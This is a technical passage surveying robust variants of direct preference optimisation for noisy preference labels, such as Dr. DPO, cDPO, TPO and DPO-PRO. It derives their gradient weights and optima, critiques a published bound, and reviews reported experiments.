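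The weights do what the method needs, so the mislabelling doesn't affect the code, but it does affect what a reader can expect from training. In KLDPO, the weights raise the objective that the model is trained to lower, so training has to improve the hardest pairs to make progress. In Dr. DPO, the model and the weights both lower the same objective, so training can make progress on a hard pair either by fitting it or by lowering its weight.

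Dr. DPO is easier to implement than KLDPO. It takes one line of code, which computes −β' × log(mean(exp(−losses/β'))) over a batch. Differentiating this expression gives the correct weights, so no explicit stop-gradient is needed.

### Which pairs pull hardest

Dr. DPO multiplies DPO's own gradient weight, 1 − σ(m), by σ(m)^(1/β'), which is smallest for contradicted pairs. Writing s for σ(m), the model's probability for the recorded label, the pull of a pair is proportional to

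s^(1/β') × (1 − s).

Wu and colleagues give both factors and describe one as boosting mismatched pairs and the other as reducing the impact of incorrect ones. They do not work out where the product peaks. Its logarithm is (1/β') log s + log(1 − s), and setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − s)/β' = s, so the peak is at

s = 1/(1 + β'), which is a margin of −log β'.

At the default of β' = 1, the peak is at s = 0.5, so near-ties have the strongest pull. The table shows the pull at several values of s before the weights are rescaled, so its values can only be compared within a column.

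| Model's probability for the recorded label | KLDPO, τ = 1 | DPO | Dr. DPO, β' = 2 | Dr. DPO, β' = 1 | Dr. DPO, β' = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The β' = 1 column is symmetric, so a pair that the model contradicts with 95% confidence pulls exactly as hard as one it agrees with at 95%. The default setting is therefore milder than the word "discounting" suggests. In the two-pair dataset, the second pair pulls 6.6 times as hard as the first under DPO and 2.7 times as hard under Dr. DPO at β' = 1. The two pull almost equally at β' = 0.5, and the first pair pulls harder only at lower values.

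Emphasizing near-ties is questionable if raters make most of their mistakes on them. *ROPO* (2024) instead uses a loss that suppresses the gradients of pairs the model is uncertain about, and it separately filters out pairs with high training loss.

For any finite β', Dr. DPO's pull on the margin goes to zero as the model disagrees more strongly with a pair. Robust statistics calls an estimator with this behaviour redescending. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that none of the existing DPO variants it analysed is redescending, and introduces Hölder-DPO as the first that provably is. If Dr. DPO was among those variants, this seems to conflict with the formula above, unless the formal definition requires more than the pull going to zero.

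### The link to losses that tolerate flipped labels

Dr. DPO turns out to be a familiar loss from image classification in disguise. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the loss

(1 − f^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1,

where f is the model's probability for the recorded label. As q goes to 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log f. At q = 1 it becomes 1 − f, which is half the mean absolute error (MAE) between the model's probabilities and the label.

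Set f = σ(m) and q = 1/β', and call the average of this loss over the dataset A. Then the average of σ(m)^(1/β') is 1 − A/β', so

Dr. DPO loss = −β' log(1 − A/β').

The right-hand side rises whenever A rises, so over the full dataset the two objectives rank all models in the same order and have the same optimum. Wu and colleagues do not mention this connection. It holds only for β' of 1 or more, because Zhang and Sabuncu's q stops at 1, and Dr. DPO's default is at the MAE end of that range. In practice, Dr. DPO rescales the weights within each batch, so a batch full of pairs the model disagrees with produces a relatively larger step than it would under generalised cross-entropy.

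The connection matters because MAE has a proven tolerance of uniform flips. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant. For a comparison pair there are two possible labels, and MAE qualifies:

(1 − σ(m)) + (1 − σ(−m)) = 1.

The DPO loss on a pair and its loss on the same pair with the preference label flipped do not add up to a constant. Their sum is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 3.10 at a margin of 3.

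Now reverse each label with probability ε. Writing ℓ for 1 − σ(m), the expected loss of a pair becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ + ε(1 − ℓ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)ℓ.

At a 20% flip rate this is 0.2 + 0.6ℓ. The flips add a constant and shrink the scale, which doesn't change which model is best as long as ε is below one half. The argument doesn't require knowing ε, and it holds for any model, including one that cannot fit every kind of pair at once. With such a model, uniform flips could lead DPO to prefer the wrong responses.

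The theorem concerns the expected loss, so it does not stop a model from memorising the particular labels it was given. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2017 finding that deep networks easily fit random labels. With one vote per pair, a model that memorised every label would fit the flipped ones too, whatever the loss. Dr. DPO can only slow memorisation, because pairs the model strongly disagrees with have little effect on the gradient.

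The protection is also weaker when the flip rate varies from pair to pair. Ghosh and colleagues show that if some model has zero loss on the clean labels, a symmetric loss still finds an equally good one, provided every pair's flip rate is below one half. If no model has zero clean loss, the learned model's clean loss can be as high as the best possible clean loss divided by 1 − 2ε_max, where ε_max is the highest flip rate of any pair. If the best clean loss is 0.05, this bound is 0.08 when ε_max is 0.2 and 0.5 when it is 0.45. A model that gives every pair 50% also has a loss of 0.5, so the second bound is uninformative. Flip rates approach one half for pairs that are nearly tied.

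In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose SymPO, which applies a symmetric loss to DPO's margin. With the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(m), which is one of their options, SymPO has the same optimum as Dr. DPO at β' = 1. They nonetheless list Dr. DPO among the methods with an extra hyperparameter to tune. They also prove that ranking the responses correctly is enough for the trained model to improve on the reference model, so margins of the wrong size do not by themselves prevent that improvement.

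They also claim that one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality, reduce to uniform flips. The reduction works for a rater who leans towards whichever answer comes first, if the order of the two responses is random, but it seems to fail for their own example. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 40% of pairs, all correctly labelled, and GPT-3.5's is better in the other 60%, where 40% of the labels are flipped. By the formula above, the GPT-3.5 group counts at only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 of its normal strength. A model that gets only the GPT-4 group right then has a lower training loss than one that gets only the GPT-3.5 group right, although it is right less often.

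Tolerance slows learning. Zhang and Sabuncu trained an image classifier with clean labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. With MAE, its accuracy peaked at 38.29% over 2,000 passes through the data, while with cross-entropy it reached 39.92% after seven. They concluded that MAE is unsuitable for hard datasets and recommended a q strictly between 0 and 1. One of their experiments uses q = 0.7, which would correspond to a β' of about 1.4.

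The slow start probably carries over only in part to preference training. With 100 categories, an untrained classifier gives the right label a probability of about 1%, where MAE has almost no pull. In DPO every pair starts at 50%, where the pull at β' = 1 is at its maximum. A pair that has drifted far to the wrong side is still hard to recover, though. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes a common remedy, mixing a robust loss with cross-entropy. Choosing a convex loss instead hardly helps, because *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* proves that, under mild conditions, only one convex loss is symmetric. For two labels that loss is a straight line in the margin, so every pair would pull equally hard throughout training.

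### Inflated margins

Pessimistic reweighting shrinks the margins of a fully flexible model, and optimistic reweighting inflates them. Take the earlier case of many votes on the same two responses, with a share p for response A, and let s be the model's probability for A. Minimising the Dr. DPO loss means maximising

p s^(1/β') + (1 − p)(1 − s)^(1/β').

Setting the derivative to zero and taking logarithms gives, for β' above 1,

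log(s/(1 − s)) = [β'/(β' − 1)] × log(p/(1 − p)).

This is KLDPO's result with −β' in place of τ. Wu and colleagues do not derive it. At β' = 2 the fitted log-odds are double the observed ones, so the model gives 99.7% probability to a choice that 95% of people prefer, and 69% to one that 60% prefer. This factor grows without limit as β' falls towards 1. At β' = 1 or below, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the majority's choice, even if the split is 55 to 45, which is wrong when people disagree because their tastes differ.

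Uniform flips shrink log-odds. Inflating the log-odds can partly offset this, but no single β' corrects every pair. With a 20% flip rate, β' would have to be about 1.7 to restore a true 95% preference and about 2.5 to restore a true 60% preference.

In this idealised case, β' = 2 has the same effect as halving DPO's β, so Dr. DPO should drift further from the reference model than DPO does. In the paper's one direct measurement, Dr. DPO instead stayed slightly closer. After training on data with 40% of the labels flipped, its KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96, compared with 8.32 for DPO. The dataset has one vote per pair and training lasted one epoch, so neither model was near its optimum.

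### The bound in Theorem 4.2

Wu and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that the average loss under any distribution within the KL ball is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the number of pairs N grows. The bound covers an "ideal" distribution in the ball that ranks every pair correctly.

The training distribution lies in every ball, so the bound must hold for it. Suppose half of a very large dataset has a loss of 0.1 and the other half a loss of 1.0. The average loss is 0.55, but the Dr. DPO loss at β' = 1 is 0.45, so the bound fails.

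The extra term does not fix this. It is proportional to b, the upper limit of the log-likelihood, which is never positive, so the term is zero or negative. The proof seems to require the largest absolute value of the log-likelihood instead. With that value, the term is about 0.06 for N = 10,000 at 95% confidence, and the total is 0.51, still below 0.55.

Appendix B.4 shows where the argument goes wrong. Its first line defines the loss under the new distribution as the average log-likelihood, without the minus sign. The proof then bounds this quantity from above by its maximum over the ball, and a ceiling on the log-likelihood is a floor on the loss. The proof also drops the product of β' and the radius ρ. With both corrected, the result reads

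average loss under Q ≥ Dr. DPO loss − β'ρ, for every Q in the ball.

Dr. DPO's loss bounds how well the model can do on a nearby distribution, while the pessimistic objective bounds how badly it can do.

The published bound holds for distributions whose average loss is no higher than the Dr. DPO loss. In the example, these distributions put at most 39% of the weight on the high-loss half of the data. If the labels in that half are flipped and the ideal distribution drops them, its average loss is 0.1 and the bound holds easily. If the labels are correct, the ideal distribution keeps them and the bound fails. The theorem therefore holds only when the high-loss pairs are mislabeled, which is what it was meant to establish.

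### When the disagreement is the model's own mistake

Dr. DPO treats the model's disagreement with a label as evidence against the label, but early in training the model may be wrong. Every margin starts at zero, regardless of what the reference model had learned, so a margin turns negative only after other pairs in the same dataset have pushed the model away from that label. If those pairs teach a shortcut, such as preferring long answers, Dr. DPO gives less weight to the labels that could correct it.

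Once the margin of such a pair becomes negative, it recovers slowly. At β' = 1 and a margin of −3, the pair's gradient is about a twentieth of its size under DPO, before rescaling. The gradient still points in the correct direction, so the margin can eventually recover.

Below β' = 1 the outcome can depend on where the model stands. The expression in the last derivation then has two local maxima, one at s = 0 and one at s = 1, and training heads for one or the other depending on which side of this point the model is on:

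log(s/(1 − s)) = −[β'/(1 − β')] × log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose 80% of the votes favour A. At β' = 0.5, a setting that Wu and colleagues describe as conservative, a model that gives A a probability below 20% moves towards B. At β' = 0.1 the threshold rises to 46%. Training starts at 50%, above both thresholds, so a model trained on this pair alone would end up favouring A. At low β', however, a small shift caused by the rest of the data is enough to take the model below the threshold.

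The length example from the previous section shows both outcomes. The longer response wins 80% of the pairs, and length is the only feature the model can use.

| What the other 20% are | What the model meets later | KLDPO, τ = 1 | DPO | Dr. DPO, β' = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real preferences of a minority | Half of users prefer short answers | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| Flipped labels | All users prefer long answers | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

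Dr. DPO has the lowest loss in the second row by a wide margin and the highest in the first by a wide margin.

Zhang and Sabuncu ran into the timing problem with a harsher version of their loss, which ignores any example whose recorded label has a probability at or below a cutoff. They warn against pruning examples at the start of training, when most probabilities are still low, and alternate between training the model and updating the set of examples it keeps. Their cutoff of 0.5 would not work in DPO, because every pair starts at exactly 0.5 and none would have a gradient. Dr. DPO has no cutoff and starts with equal weights on all pairs, so for a short time it does not favor the pairs the model agrees with. Starting with a high β' and lowering it later would lengthen that time. Wu and colleagues leave adjusting the robustness during training to future work.

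### Majority votes as labels

The risk is greatest when the model also writes the labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, apply Dr. DPO's weighting in that setting. The model keeps training on the test questions themselves, without access to the correct answers. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 responses to each question.
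2. The method picks one final answer as the presumed correct one, in the basic version by majority vote.
3. It pairs responses that give this answer with responses that don't, eight pairs per question, and labels the former as winners.
4. It trains on these pairs with a DPO loss, using the model from the start of the round as the reference.

Wang and colleagues' variant, PC-Dr.DPO, computes the optimistic weights separately for each question and sets the temperature β' to twice the share of responses that gave the most common answer. A question with 90% agreement gets β' = 1.8 and nearly even weights, while one with 30% agreement gets β' = 0.6 and more uneven weights. They prove that a lower temperature reduces an upper bound on the size of the update, so questions with a split vote should change the model less.

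This differs from Dr. DPO because all eight pairs for a question share one presumed answer, so their labels are either all right or all wrong. Moving weight among the eight therefore cannot single out a bad label. It can at most shrink the step, and even that effect may be small. The reference is reset every round, so all margins start at zero and the weights start equal at any temperature. The weights separate only as later gradient steps in the round move the margins, and with β = 0.1 they separate slowly. If one pair's relative log-probability shifts by 2 and another's does not shift, their weights differ by about 10% at β' = 1.

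Wang and colleagues compared PC-Dr.DPO with three other methods that learn from the model's own answers, using five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six mathematics and science benchmarks. They report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of the three in 24 of 30 settings. According to their table, 18 of these are outright wins, four are ties, and two are settings on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition where every method collapsed. Some margins are small, such as 28.0% against 27.9%, and the AIME sets have only 30 questions each.

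Their ablations support the adaptive temperature more than the reweighting. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with a constant temperature scored 42.0% on the AMC competition questions and 72.3% on MATH500, compared with 45.8% and 73.3% for the full method. No ablation turns the reweighting off, so the results don't show how much of the gain over the other methods comes from it. Two additions also contribute. One replaces the majority vote with a score based on which answers the last update made more likely. The other stores the responses to a question the first time they all agree, and trains the model back towards them if a later round picks a different answer. Both make training depend more on the model's own past judgments.

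Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a majority vote can be wrong. The most common answer in a sample of 32 responses may differ from the answer the model gives most often, which becomes less likely with more responses. The answer the model gives most often may also be wrong, in which case more responses only make the wrong label more certain. Their method addresses the first problem, and they say the model generally cannot detect the second without outside help.

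In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the 2025 AIME questions, and the majority answers it presumed correct were almost always wrong. Agreement among its responses rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. PC-Dr.DPO raises the temperature towards 2 as agreement rises, which evens out the weights, so the safeguard weakens as the model becomes more confidently wrong. The three other methods also collapsed on these questions, which suggests that the labels, rather than the weighting, were the main cause.

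## Letting the adversary change each pair's label

Reweighting changes how much a recorded label counts, but not the label itself. Methods based on per-pair label uncertainty instead leave every pair at its ordinary weight and let the adversary change the probability that its label is right, within a limit and separately for each pair.

Kim and colleagues make the main argument for letting the adversary change only the labels. A developer chooses the prompts and generates the responses, so collecting more data reduces uncertainty about them. Labels stay uncertain however many the developer collects, because people disagree and contradict themselves, and model judges make errors. An adversary that reweights whole pairs can also put a lot of weight on prompts that users would almost never send, which makes training more cautious than it needs to be.

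### A limit on flips

Suppose a recorded label is wrong with probability e. Reversing a label changes the DPO loss by exactly the margin m, so the expected loss of the pair is

(1 − e) × loss(m) + e × loss(−m) = loss(m) + e × m.

This is a straight line in e. If the adversary may choose any e between 0 and ρ, the worst choice depends only on the sign of the margin. For a positive margin it is e = ρ, because a flip would hurt a model that agrees with the label. For a negative margin it is e = 0, because a flip would help. The worst-case loss is therefore

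loss(m) + ρ × max(m, 0).

Jian and Yang use this loss as the label-level part of TPO. They describe the limit as a Wasserstein ball over the two possible labels. The labels are a distance of 1 apart, so the Wasserstein distance equals the probability moved from one label to the other.

Ordinary DPO always gains from a larger margin. Here the slope for positive margins is ρ − σ(−m), which reaches zero at

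m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

The best margin is 2.20 at ρ = 0.1, where the model gives the recorded label a probability of 90%. It is 4.60 at ρ = 0.01 and zero once ρ reaches one half. At ρ = 0.1, a model that memorises a flipped label under this loss stops at 90% confidence in the wrong response instead of approaching certainty.

### The same loss as label smoothing

Eric Mitchell proposed a correction called cDPO, short for conservative DPO, in a 2023 note on DPO with noisy preferences. It assumes a flip rate ε and trains on the expected loss above, with e fixed at ε:

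loss(m) + ε × m.

For positive margins, this is TPO's label-level loss with ε in place of ρ, so a loss derived from a noise model is also a worst-case loss. Jian and Yang do not draw this connection, but it follows from the algebra above.

The two losses differ when the model contradicts a label. The flip-rate correction subtracts ε × |m| from the loss of such a pair, because under its assumptions some contradicted labels are wrong, while the worst-case loss subtracts nothing. The table shows both at a value of 0.1 on the two-pair dataset from earlier. A positive pull raises the margin.

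| | Pair the model agrees with (m = 2.25) | Pair the model contradicts (m = −0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: loss, pull | 0.10, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.63 |
| cDPO: loss, pull | 0.33, about 0 | 0.95, 0.53 |
| TPO label term: loss, pull | 0.33, about 0 | 1.00, 0.63 |

Both losses shift training towards the contradicted pair in relative terms, as pessimistic reweighting does, but much more mildly. KLDPO at τ = 1 multiplies the weight of a strongly contradicted pair many times over. Under these two losses, no pair gets a larger gradient than in plain DPO, and the shift arises only because pairs the model has already learned get smaller gradients.

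With one vote per pair, both losses lead a fully flexible model to the same margin. They come apart in the earlier case of many votes on the same two responses, with a share p for response A. Minimising the average loss gives these probabilities for A:

- cDPO: (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)
- TPO label term: (1 − ρ)p, or one half if that is larger (for p above one half)

In the earlier example, uniform flips at 20% reduce a true 95% preference to 77%, and plain DPO gives a margin of 1.2 instead of 2.9. With ε or ρ set to the correct value of 0.2, cDPO gives 0.67 and the worst-case loss gives 0.47. Both are further from the true margin than plain DPO, because the flips have already shrunk the preference and the loss shrinks it again. At this setting, the worst-case loss also treats any majority below 62.5% as a tie, while cDPO always favors the majority's choice.

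Jian and Yang tested the label term on the Open LLM Leaderboard by changing only the label radius ρ, with TPO's group and prompt components switched on. On the instruction-following test IFEval, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.8% with ρ = 0, 53.0% with ρ = 0.01 and 53.1% with ρ = 0.05. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% with ρ = 0, rose to 79.6% at ρ = 0.005 and fell to 77.5% at ρ = 0.01. Scores on the other five tests moved by at most 1.6 points, and the largest change was a drop in mathematics. The label term seems to help instruction following a little, at a radius that differs between models.

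### A ball around a soft label

A single radius treats a close call and an obvious choice alike. DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, instead starts from a soft label q for one of the two responses and lets the adversary move further when q is near one half. The adversary may choose any probability p with

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ,

which is a chi-squared ball for a choice with two outcomes. Solving for p, the furthest it can move is

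√(ρ q(1 − q)).

The quantity √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of a single vote, so ρ = 0.1 lets the adversary move the label by about a third of a standard deviation. The expected loss is again linear in p, so the worst case is at one end of the allowed range and can be computed in one line, without a search. The adversary lowers p if the model favours the response that q refers to, and raises p if the model favours the other response.

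If q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move the probability by √(0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.145, lowering it to 0.555 for a model that agrees with the label. This reduces the best margin from log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to log(0.555/0.445) = 0.22. The model should still favour the same response, but with probability 55.5% instead of 70%.

For a weaker preference the adversary can push the probability past one half. The best margin is then zero, because moving it in either direction lets the adversary tip the label against the model. This happens whenever q lies within

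½ √(ρ/(1 + ρ))

of one half. At ρ = 0.1 that distance is 0.151, so DPO-PRO treats every pair with q between about 0.35 and 0.65 as a tie. The table gives the best margins for the three radii that Kim and colleagues tested.

| Radius ρ | Range of q treated as a tie | Best margin, q = 0.6 | Best margin, q = 0.7 | Best margin, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | 0.50 only | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
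| 0.008 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 1.93 |
| 0.03 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.42 |

Kim and colleagues rewrite this loss as DPO on soft labels plus a penalty. The penalty equals √(ρ q(1 − q)) × |m| unless the probability reaches 0 or 1, and they interpret it as discouraging confidence where the evidence is weak. The absolute value explains the ties. Its slope doesn't shrink as the margin approaches zero, so a weak preference cannot move the margin away from zero.

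*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) arrives at a similar penalty for online training, where the current model generates the pairs and a person or reward model labels them. It lets every preference probability move by the same amount ρ, and the extra term is ρ times the average absolute margin. At ρ = 0.1, a 90% preference becomes 80% and a 55% preference becomes a tie. DPO-PRO changes clear preferences less. At a radius that moves a 50% preference by 0.1, it moves a 90% preference by only 0.06. Because the pairs in online training come from the model itself, a model that gives the same response every time has a margin of zero on every pair, and its penalty is zero. The term therefore does not by itself keep the model close to its starting point.

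### Where the soft labels come from

Kim and colleagues list several sources for q. A dataset with several votes per pair gives a vote share directly. A developer can ask a model judge the same question many times and average the answers, ask it for a numerical score, or read off the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a reward model's scores into a probability.

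Many datasets have one vote per pair, so q is 0 or 1. The term q(1 − q) is then zero, the ball shrinks to a point, and the loss is that of plain DPO. Kim and colleagues present this as a sensible default that takes a yes-or-no label as the truth, but it also leaves the method with no protection on the datasets where the labels are least certain. Collecting a few votes per pair only partly solves this problem. If 70% of people favour a response, three annotators all agree 37% of the time, and DPO-PRO then allows no uncertainty.

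For developers who want robustness with yes-or-no labels, they suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε before applying the ball, which leads back to the losses already described. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move the label by 0.069, enough to raise the recorded label's probability back to 1 when the model disagrees with it and lower it to 0.881 when the model agrees. The result is TPO's label-level loss with a radius of 0.119.

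A soft label from a model also measures the model's confidence, which may be misplaced. A reward model that strongly prefers long answers will give q near 1 to a long, mistaken answer. At q = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move the probability by only 0.03.

### Results on UltraFeedback

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 comparisons. A reward model, Eurus 7B, supplied the probabilities that they took as the truth, q*. They then trained on a noisy version,

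q_α = (1 − α)q* + α(1 − q*),

with α at 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The language model was Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters. It went through two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning and one of preference training. The table shows how often its responses beat the dataset's preferred response, in per cent, according to the same reward model and according to a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Reward model, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | Judge, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
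|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but by their own figures it loses at α = 0.3, where both baselines beat all three versions of DPO-PRO on win rate and average reward (754 for Dr. DPO and 729 for DPO, against 713 for the best DPO-PRO). The judge prefers both baselines at α = 0 as well. DPO-PRO leads on every measure only at α = 0.6.

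That setting is a strange test of robustness, because it reverses most labels. Rearranging the formula gives

q_α − ½ = (1 − 2α)(q* − ½),

and at α = 0.6 the factor is −0.2. Every soft label changes sides, and a response that truly wins 100% of the time appears to lose by 60 to 40. Without being told α, no method can recover the right preference from these labels. The best it can do is learn as little as possible. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 does this by design, since all the noisy labels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, inside the range that it treats as ties. Its ideal margin is zero for every pair, which is where training starts.

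The same reasoning explains why the row at ρ = 0.1 is flat. At α = 0.3 the factor is 0.4, and the method ignores every pair whose true probability lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. The noise does it little harm because it learns only from the most one-sided pairs. The results don't include the model before preference training, so they don't show whether any method at α = 0.6 improved on it.

The Dr. DPO baseline is also doubtful. The appendix gives its objective as β' log(average of exp(loss/β')), which is KLDPO's pessimistic objective with the temperature renamed. If the code followed that formula, the experiment did not test optimistic reweighting. The training batches also held only two pairs, which leaves either kind of reweighting very few pairs to weight against each other. DPO-PRO handles each pair on its own, so small batches don't affect it. That is a practical advantage, but it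 makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Writing reward functions for a health programme

The other experiment uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends automated voice messages with health advice to expectant and new mothers. Health workers can also phone a limited number of them each week, 210 out of 2,100 in the simulation. A planning algorithm chooses whom to call using a reward function that specifies whose engagement matters most. The language model writes this function from an instruction such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries".

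Judging such a function is hard, because its quality only shows in the calls that the planner makes with it. Kim and colleagues built the training data in four steps:

1. Take 190 instructions and have a language model write 20 candidate reward functions for each.
2. Run the planner with each function and record which groups of mothers benefit.
3. Sample 50 pairs of functions per instruction, which makes 9,500 pairs.
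4. Ask GPT-4o-mini ten times which function in each pair is better, and use the share of votes as q.

They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using ρ = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini then compared the outcome of each generated function with that of a function from the training data.

| Noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| α = 0.3 | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

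Without added noise, DPO-PRO scores almost 20 points below plain DPO. With noise, it leads by almost as much. Oddly, DPO-PRO's score rises from 35.3% to 63.9% when the labels get worse. The noise adds no information, since it only moves every soft label closer to one half. But it makes DPO-PRO train toward much smaller margins, because a unanimous vote of ten becomes q = 0.7 and the best margin drops from unlimited to 0.22. One explanation is that preference training on this small dataset harmed the model, and the noise limited the harm by weakening the training. Another is that the evaluation is very noisy. Kim and colleagues give no error bars and no score for the model before preference training, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

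Kim and colleagues also show reward functions from both models for two instructions. Asked to prioritise midday calls to mothers registered through an NGO, the DPO model rewarded two time slots and gave more weight to the late-morning one. The DPO-PRO model rewarded only the slot from 12:30 to 3 pm. They see this as caution about an ambiguous instruction, which fits the theory, but two examples are weak evidence of a general tendency.

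*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a version of the work written for a public-health audience, adds a comparison with a system that repeatedly revises its reward function after seeing simulated results. It reports that DPO-PRO performs similarly and costs much less per use, which matters to a nonprofit that cannot send private data to a large commercial model.

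### Ranked lists

Some datasets rank several responses to a prompt, and a ranking can be wrong in more ways than a single comparison. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends label uncertainty to rankings. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking of K responses as a series of choices. The first choice is the best of all K responses, the second is the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. At each step, a response is chosen with probability proportional to exp(score). With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss is the DPO loss.

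The adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other ranking, so the robust loss is

(1 − ρ) × loss(recorded ranking) + ρ × loss(worst ranking).

Sorting the responses by score is enough to find the worst ranking. Trying every ranking would take a lot of computation, since four responses have 24 possible rankings and ten have more than 3 million. The loss of a ranking is the sum, over the choices, of the logarithm of the total exp(score) of the responses still available, minus the sum of all the scores. The sum of the scores is the same for every ranking, and the first term is largest when high-scoring responses stay in the pool as long as possible. The worst ranking therefore lists the responses from lowest score to highest, which is the reverse of the model's own ranking.

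For example, suppose the model gives three responses scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the recorded ranking agrees with that order. The recorded ranking has a loss of 0.72, the reversed ranking has a loss of 3.72, and the robust loss at ρ = 0.1 is 1.02. With two responses, the formula reduces to loss(m) + ρ × max(m, 0), which is the same as TPO's label term.

Wu, Qian and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, which has four ranked responses per prompt, and corrupted some training rankings in one of two ways. A near-tie error swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores. A top-rank error moves a worse response to first place. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model as Kendall's τ, which measures agreement with the clean rankings and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

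| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

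Most of the improvement over DPO comes from using the whole ranking. The robust term at ρ = 0.05 helps a little in every damaged setting, both on this model and on a smaller one with 0.6 billion parameters, but lowers performance by about 0.01 on clean rankings. The range of useful radii is narrow, since at ρ = 0.1 the robust loss beats ordinary Plackett-Luce in only one of the eight damaged settings.

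These experiments also test KLDPO with wrong labels. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it beats DPO when the rankings are clean and when the errors are between nearly tied responses, where a mistake does little harm. It falls behind DPO when every ranking has the wrong response on top. The results for the smaller model show no clear pattern.

A further experiment used the method online, with the model generating two or four responses to each prompt and a reward model ranking them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The 8-billion-parameter model won 24.6% of these comparisons before preference training. After training on lists of four, it won 23.8% without the robust term and 28.9% with ρ = 0.05, but only 24.2% with ρ = 0.02. With two responses per prompt, it won 27.7% at ρ = 0.05. The smaller model did best at ρ = 0.02. Robustness seems to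 help here, though the gains depend on choosing the right ρ for each model.

### A separate scale for each pair

*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses a ball around each pair, but for a different purpose. Its method is designed to address the fact that a label shows which response won but not by how much. The paper calls this aim "orthogonal" to distributional robustness, although it borrows the mathematics.

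Their ball is centred on a 50/50 split instead of the recorded label. The adversary chooses a probability p of charging the model −m, with no charge otherwise, and pays for the KL divergence between this choice and an even split. At a price of 1, the worst case is the DPO loss minus the constant log 2, so ordinary DPO is already a worst-case loss of this kind. A limit ρ₀ on the divergence makes the price adjustable, and each pair receives its own price τ, chosen to minimise

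τ × loss(m/τ) − (log 2 − ρ₀) × τ

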